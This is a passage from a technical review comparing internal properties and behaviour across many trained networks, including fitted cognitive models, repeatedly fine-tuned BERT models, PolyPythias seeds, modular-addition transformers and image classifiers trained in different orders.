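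These networks learned to solve the tasks, not to reproduce anyone's responses, so their errors do not measure the person's behaviour. The gradient range is effectively a hyperparameter whose value comes from a scan, and it could cause both low error and stable fixed points. Abulikemu and colleagues note that very different patterns of connections can produce similar performance.

The evidence for a link to human behaviour comes from cognitive tests of 302 participants. Those with a larger gradient range tended to score slightly higher. After adjusting for diagnosis and other factors, a range one standard deviation larger corresponded to a test score 0.11 standard deviations higher. The scan affects the network only through the gradient, so the network contains no further information about the person. Researchers can use the network to propose why the gradient might matter, but they need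 measurements from people to test the proposal.

### Is the correlation circular?

The main objection to fitted networks is that a network fitted to a person's choices contains no information about that person beyond those choices, so its internals are not independent evidence about the brain. For example, if a one-unit network behaves exactly like a Rescorla–Wagner learner, its eigenvalue is one minus the learning rate. The two would correlate perfectly across people because they describe the same behaviour in two ways.

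In larger networks, the outcome is harder to predict. Jaffe and colleagues found that alignment predicted the congruency effect, but flanker information could have predicted it instead. Such results can show which of several mechanisms the fitted networks use. The person's brain may still use a different mechanism, because networks with the same outputs can have very different internals.

#### Held-out trials

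Part of the circularity comes from chance fluctuations in a subject's choices. Researchers can address this part by fitting the behavioural model and the network to different halves of the trials.

Jaffe and colleagues measured alignment and congruency effects on the 5,000 reserved trials. Because both measures came from the same fitted network, a chance feature of the training trials could still have affected both. Comparing the network's alignment with the person's own congruency effect on reserved trials would be safer, but it would not solve the basic problem that all the evidence comes from behaviour.

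#### Refitting from new seeds

Fitting several networks to each person from different seeds shows how much an internal property depends on the training run. If the property varies as much between seeds for one person as it does between people, its reliability with one network per person is 0.5. Averaging over five networks per person raises the reliability to 0.83.

Jaffe and colleagues started all their models from the same seed. This prevents different starting weights from obscuring differences between people, but the relation with alignment might depend on that particular seed. They also excluded 10 of their 85 training runs because those 10 failed. Repeating them with new seeds would show whether they failed by chance or because of the people being modelled.

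Li and colleagues report that networks trained on different subsets of a subject's data made consistent predictions. But any two of those subsets shared most of their trials, and networks that make consistent predictions can still differ internally. For very small networks, plotting ΔL against L avoids much of the arbitrariness of a large hidden layer, because the plot stays the same if the hidden unit is rescaled or its sign is reversed.

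#### Neural data

Only brain measurements can show whether the network's internals resemble the subject's. For task-DyVA, Medical Xpress (2023) quotes Jaffe describing a longer-term goal of fitting brain scans and behaviour together. *Convergent neural dynamical systems for task control* provides a suitable method, fitting the same statistical model of changing states to task-switching networks and to human brain recordings so that their dynamics can be compared directly. But those networks learned to perform the tasks rather than imitate individual people, so a resemblance on average would not explain why one person has a larger switch cost than another.

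Testing individual differences would require choices and recordings of brain activity from the same subjects, as in the study of rats by Pagan and colleagues. Researchers would fit a network to each subject's choices, measure an internal property of the network, and test whether it predicts the corresponding property of the subject's brain activity. They should also check whether the network predicts brain activity better than a simple behavioural parameter does. For example, if the eigenvalue of a fitted network correlates with how slowly brain activity decays, but the subject's learning rate correlates with it just as strongly, the network is no better a predictor than the learning rate.

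## Image, arithmetic and language models trained many times

Most of the networks discussed so far are small and recurrent. Researchers have also trained language models, image classifiers and arithmetic networks many times, and these too can perform similarly on a standard test but differ internally and in their responses to unusual inputs. Almost none of these studies fits a behavioural model to each network. They rely on direct measures such as accuracy on a special test, and several examine internals without relating them to behaviour.

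### A hundred copies of BERT

BERT is a language model that Google trained on a large amount of text. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further for a particular task, 100 times on MNLI, a data set of sentence pairs. The model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All runs started from the same BERT weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top.

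On MNLI's standard test, the models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two models agreed on 93.1% of the pairs on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that exposes shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This fails when the subject and object are swapped, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on such swaps ranged from 0% to 66%, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. Even with 100 independent pairs, chance would produce a standard deviation of only about 4 points, so most of this variation reflects real differences between the models.

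Differences between runs on a standard test can be much less reliable. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across runs, but the paper estimates that this would fall to 0.21 points with unlimited test data. The reliability of the smaller model's score is therefore about (0.21/0.80)² = 0.07, so even an internal property perfectly related to true accuracy would correlate with the measured score at only about 0.26. For the larger model, the two standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points, giving a reliability of 0.86.

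HANS accuracy has a different weakness. It combines a model's ability to tell valid inferences from invalid ones with its general readiness to accept an inference. Signal detection theory, a standard behavioural model for yes-or-no judgements, separates the two. Its sensitivity parameter is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the proportion of valid inferences the model accepts, F is the proportion of invalid ones it accepts, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. On pairs that test the same-words shortcut, the BERT models accepted 96% of valid inferences and 72% of invalid ones on average, which gives d′ = 1.17. A model that accepted 80% and 45% would be right about more of the invalid pairs, but its d′ would be only 0.97. It would simply be more reluctant to accept anything.

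The ranges McCoy and colleagues report show that sensitivity varied, although they did not fit this model. Every network accepted between 93% and 98% of the valid pairs, while accuracy on the invalid pairs ranged from 5% to 55%. The network with the highest accuracy on invalid pairs therefore had a d′ of at least about 1.6, and the one with the lowest had a d′ of at most about 0.4.

### Linear mode connectivity

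Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for an internal difference between the same 100 models. They studied the loss surface, which gives the network's error (its loss) for every possible setting of the weights. To compare two models with weights θ₁ and θ₂, they tested networks on the straight line between them:

θ(α) = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂, with α between 0 and 1

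The two models are linearly connected if the loss does not rise along this line. If it does, the barrier height is the largest amount by which the loss exceeds a linear interpolation between the losses at the two ends.

For example, the earlier one-unit network, whose weights must satisfy ab = 2, can be given the loss (ab − 2)². The midpoint of the solutions (1, 2) and (2, 1) is (1.5, 1.5), where the loss is only 0.06, while the midpoint of (√2, √2) and (−√2, −√2) is (0, 0), where the loss is 4. All four solutions produce identical outputs, so a barrier can arise merely because one network has reversed signs or differently numbered units. Juneja and colleagues searched for a renumbering that would align their models and found that the units already matched, probably because every model started from the same BERT weights.

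Barrier height can miss a ridge that lies inside a valley. If the loss at five evenly spaced points along the line is 1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.5 and 1, it never exceeds the value at the ends, so the barrier height is zero. But the barrier between the second and fourth points is 0.4. Juneja and colleagues therefore used the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any part of the line.

#### Two clusters of models

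Juneja and colleagues computed the convexity gap for every pair of models and used it as a distance to divide the models into two clusters, of 88 and 12. Models within a cluster were well connected, while high barriers separated the clusters. The smaller cluster did much worse on HANS pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first but does not follow from it. They repeated the analysis with BERT models fine-tuned to recognise duplicate questions or ungrammatical sentences.

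| Task | Standard test, larger cluster | Standard test, smaller cluster | Special test, larger cluster | Special test, smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (accuracy) | 0.844 | 0.839 | 0.301 | 0.096 |
| Duplicate questions (F1 score) | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| Grammar (correlation with labels) | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.576 |

They placed the models on a map based on the convexity gaps and gave each model one number, the difference between its distances to the two cluster centres. The correlation between this number and HANS accuracy had a magnitude of 0.65 when they estimated losses from 256 examples, and a larger one with 512. With 100 models, the 95% interval around 0.65 is 0.52 to 0.75. Using barrier height instead of the convexity gap reduced the magnitude to 0.49. The sharpness of the loss surface around each model, which some researchers have linked to generalization,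 was a poor predictor.

Of these studies of larger models, this one comes closest to relating a behavioural tendency to an internal property across a population. The models differ only in their seed, and the test that measures the behaviour was not used to find the clusters.

#### How much the clusters explain

Cluster membership accounts for about 29% of the variance in HANS accuracy, judging from the averages and standard deviations that Juneja and colleagues report, so most of the variation lies between models in the same cluster. The clusters' scores also overlap. The best model in the smaller cluster scored about 16%, and if scores in the larger cluster are roughly normal, eight or nine of its 88 models scored no better. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), which analyses the same models, therefore goes too far in describing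 a split by HANS accuracy as essentially equivalent to a split by connectivity.

Overall performance is a possible common cause. The clusters differ by only half a percentage point on the standard test, but scores on that test vary so little that cluster membership accounts for about 40% of their variance, though rounding in the published figures makes this estimate rough. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge the relation but doubt that general quality explains the clusters. Models that did well on the HANS test of a different shortcut, one that depends on grammatical structure, tended to belong to the smaller cluster, whereas a cluster of generally worse models should do worse on both tests. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the smaller cluster treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words, while the larger one uses some grammar, including grammatical shortcuts. A partial correlation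 adjusting for standard accuracy would be a useful further check.

Plain distance between the models' weights also produced clear clusters that predicted HANS accuracy, and Juneja and colleagues suggest that distance could be more important than the barriers. Neither measure shows how a model processes a sentence, so researchers would still need to find the units or connections responsible for the shortcut.

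The result also varies between tasks and models. On the duplicate-question task, the clusters differed by only about one point on the special test, which is weak evidence of separate strategies. On the grammar task, the smaller cluster contained only one of the 48 models. RoBERTa, a version of BERT with longer initial training, showed no clear clusters on the inference task and did better on HANS. Longer initial training may leave fewer distinct strategies for fine-tuning to reach.

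### Fifty language models trained from scratch

McCoy and colleagues expected even more variation if researchers also repeated BERT's initial training. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) repeats the initial training of the Pythia language models, which predict the next word in a text. It adds 45 runs to five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed changes both the starting weights and how the training text is divided into batches.

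Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly stable across seeds, but individual answers were not. van der Wal and colleagues compared each model's answers with those of the seed-0 model of the same size, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By the end of training, κ was about 0.5 on two science tests. If chance agreement is 25%, as with four equally popular options, this means two models gave the same answer to about 62% of the questions. The fine-tuned BERT models agreed much more often, but they did a different task and were more accurate.

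The internal measures varied less. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from each model's hidden activity. The classifiers' scores were similar across seeds and changed similarly during training, so they are unlikely to explain why two models trained with different seeds answer differently. The models varied more on tests of gender bias, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute this mainly to unreliable tests.

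#### Predicting performance from the weights

Two of the ten largest models were outliers, with sudden rises in loss during training and poor final accuracy. To see whether the weights reflected this, the researchers computed summary statistics of the weights at each checkpoint and used a hidden Markov model to assign each checkpoint to one of five states. The other eight runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers skipped a state and later returned to an earlier one, and their sequences became unusual long before their accuracy fell.

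The researchers then used a population design, predicting each run's final accuracy from the number of checkpoints it spent in each state. From the smallest model size to the largest, the regression explained 75%, 64%, 41%, 3% and 99% of the variance.

With only ten runs per size, such percentages are easy to overestimate. The five counts always add up to the same total, so only four can vary freely. Four unrelated predictors would on average explain 44% of the variance in ten runs, and even 75% is not significant at p < 0.05.

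The 99% figure is significant but depends heavily on the outliers. For each run, the paper lists a value that it labels a regression coefficient but that is apparently the predicted score. A single run accounts for about 80% of the variance in these values. The analysis therefore detects failed training well. Repeating it on the eight normal runs, with more seeds, would show whether it also explains ordinary differences in performance. Reliable predictions required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so the method does not yet provide early warning.

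### Two algorithms for modular addition

Researchers understand small networks trained on modular addition much better than language models, whose answers they cannot yet fully explain. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so with 12 numbers, 8 + 6 = 2. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to add numbers modulo 59. Such networks often place the numbers on a circle, with the number a at angle wa. They then compute the answer in one of two ways.

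The "clock" algorithm, which other researchers had found earlier, adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

The network gives each candidate answer c a score of cos w(a + b − c), which is highest for the correct sum. The "pizza" algorithm instead takes the point halfway between a and b and works out which slice of the disc contains it. The score becomes

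|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor is the distance of the halfway point from the centre. With 12 numbers on one circle, the correct answer to 8 + 6 scores 0.87, but the correct answer to 7 + 1 scores 0, because 7 and 1 lie opposite each other and their halfway point is the centre. Networks compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently, so a pair that lies opposite on one circle is closer together on another.

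#### Telling the algorithms apart

Clock and pizza networks can both be 100% accurate, so Zhong and colleagues defined two other measures to tell them apart. Distance irrelevance is a behavioural measure, calculated only from the network's outputs. It is low when the score of the correct answer depends mainly on the difference between the two inputs, as in the pizza algorithm. Gradient symmetricity compares how a small change in each input's internal code would affect a score, and equals 1 when both changes have the same effect. In one example, a pizza network had a distance irrelevance of 0.17 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.99, while a clock network had values of 0.85 and 0.33.

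Across all the main experiments, networks with low distance irrelevance almost always had a gradient symmetricity close to 1. This in effect compares behaviour with an internal property across a population. But the networks also differed in width and in a hyperparameter called the attention rate. Attention is the part of a transformer that determines how much each input contributes to later processing. At a rate of 0 both inputs always have equal weight, and at a rate of 1 the network sets the weights itself.

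Networks tended to learn the clock algorithm at high attention rates and the pizza algorithm at low ones, and wider networks needed a higher rate to switch to the clock. Equal attention weights probably also make the gradients more symmetric whichever algorithm a network uses, so the attention rate could produce part of the relation by itself. Training many seeds at one setting near the switch would test whether the relation holds without this common cause.

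Zhong and colleagues also compared the two formulas on the example pizza network. When they restricted its input codes to one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the outputs and the clock formula about 75%. This resembles a comparison of behavioural models, but it was done on only one network, which had been altered.

#### Later work on the two algorithms

Later studies question whether the algorithms differ. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) grouped all the units that take part in each circle and analysed the shape of their joint activity. Across hundreds of circuits, they found equivalent shapes in networks with fixed and trainable attention, and concluded that both types implement the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*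 (2025) also proposes a single algorithm, at a more abstract level.

Whether two networks use the same algorithm depends partly on how detailed the description is. Even if the shapes are equivalent, the example networks' scores still depend differently on the distance between the inputs, and an abstract algorithm common to both cannot explain that difference. The more detailed description is therefore more useful for relating internals to behaviour.

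Circular structure may be less universal than it appears. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached full accuracy met their criterion for circular codes, as did 6% to 12% of the deeper ones. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless cites Zhong and colleagues among its evidence that circular structure is a robust regularity. Their criterion is strict. It requires each of the four main directions in the codes to be almost a pure wave, so it could reject a network that mixes several circles. Even so, researchers cannot assume that a network outside the circular group uses either algorithm.

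### From addition to other groups

Modular addition is an example of composition in a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) used several groups to test whether networks arrive at the same solution. Their main example is the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements, a and b, and must output their combination, ab.

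They proposed that networks use a representation of the group, which assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). A network would look up the matrices for a and b, multiply them, and score each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. The correct answer has the highest trace. For addition, the matrices are rotations and the score equals the clock's, apart from a factor of 2.

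For the five objects, one representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. Its trace equals the number of objects that ab and c put in the same place, minus one, so the correct answer scores 4 and an answer with two objects swapped scores 2. A simpler representation, the sign, records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps.

Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on this group with different seeds. Most learned two representations, typically the sign representation and the 4 × 4 one above, but others learned different sets or larger numbers, and none learned the group's only 6 × 6 representation. The researchers call this weak universality, because the networks share a family of solutions but each learns its own selection. This is convenient for studying individual differences, because the number of representations is an internal property that varies with the seed alone.

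#### Behaviour that fits a formula

This study also comes closest to fitting a behavioural model to each network. If a network uses the algorithm, its scores should be a weighted sum of traces, and researchers can estimate the weights in that sum from the outputs alone. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues analysed in detail, the scores had a correlation of 0.51 with the traces of the sign and 0.77 with those of the 4 × 4 representation. Together, these traces accounted for 85% of the variance in the scores. Inside the network, the sign accounted for only 7% of the variance in the input weights and the 4 × 4 representation for 93%.

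The researchers used these correlations to count the representations in each of the 50 networks. They did not test whether a representation with more influence on a network's scores also takes up more of its input weights. That test would relate a fitted behavioural parameter to an internal property across networks that differ only in their seed.

A good fit would still not show how the networks compute their answers. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) reports almost no evidence of matrix multiplication in networks trained on such groups. It proposes that they count shared cosets, which are certain subsets of the group. One type of coset contains every rearrangement that puts a given object in a given place. The number of these cosets that contain both ab and c equals the number of objects that ab and c put in the same place, which is the trace plus one. A network that counts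 cosets and one that multiplies matrices could therefore rank the answers the same way for every input.

Whether networks universally multiply representations remains unsettled. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* treats the coset result as a refutation of this claim. But *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) extends the matrix algorithm to multiplication tables that are not groups, and *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) develops a theory of how training on the complete table leads to such representations.

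### Training history in image classifiers

The experiments on language and arithmetic models varied seeds or hyperparameters. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, preprint, September 2026) instead varied the order in which networks learned. Mutlu trained 20 pairs of small image classifiers on handwritten digits, with the same starting weights within each pair. One network learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on the same images of all ten digits, in the same sequence.

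In 16 of the 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and came within 0.2 percentage points of each other during the first 10,000 updates of this shared phase. Mutlu measured the remaining internal difference as one minus the average CKA similarity at two layers. This difference averaged 0.139 in the matched pairs (95% interval 0.127 to 0.153), and the two networks disagreed on 3.06% of images. The internal difference persisted in five pairs trained for 50,000 updates, averaging 0.190. It also appeared when both networks learned all ten digits from the start but one saw upright images first and the other saw rotated ones first.

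Mutlu also trained new linear classifiers on each network's hidden activity. With 500 labelled images per digit, the classifiers' average accuracy differed by only 0.09 points between the two training orders. The networks therefore contain almost the same readily accessible information about the digits, but it is arranged differently.

A disagreement of 3% is close to the largest possible for networks this accurate. After 10,000 updates, the average error rates for the two training orders were 1.40% and 1.52%, so two networks that never made a mistake on the same image would disagree on 2.92% of images. The average disagreement over all 20 pairs was 2.74%. If these figures come from the same test images, nearly every mistake was made by only one network of a pair, even though their accuracy had converged.

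The experiment lacks a baseline for the size of the internal difference. Mehrer and colleagues found large differences between image classifiers that varied only in their starting weights. A different order of images within each phase might also produce a score near 0.139. Mutlu could test this by training pairs on the same tasks in the same order but shuffling the images differently. Reversing the tasks would have to produce a larger difference than reshuffling the images to show that task order matters more than other small changes in training. The networks are also small, and recognising handwritten digits is an easy task.

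Mutlu did not fit a behavioural model or test whether pairs with a larger internal difference disagree more often. One comparison suggests they might. Replacing the networks' rectified linear units with a variant that never switches off completely reduced the average internal difference from 0.155 to 0.115 and disagreement from 2.56% to 1.44%. But the comparison used only five pairs, the internal change was not significant in the usual tests (p = 0.097), and the type of unit could have affected both measures separately. The 16 matched pairs would allow a better test because they all use the same type of unit and their internal differences range from 0.103 to 0.212, although only a correlation above about 0.5 would be significant.
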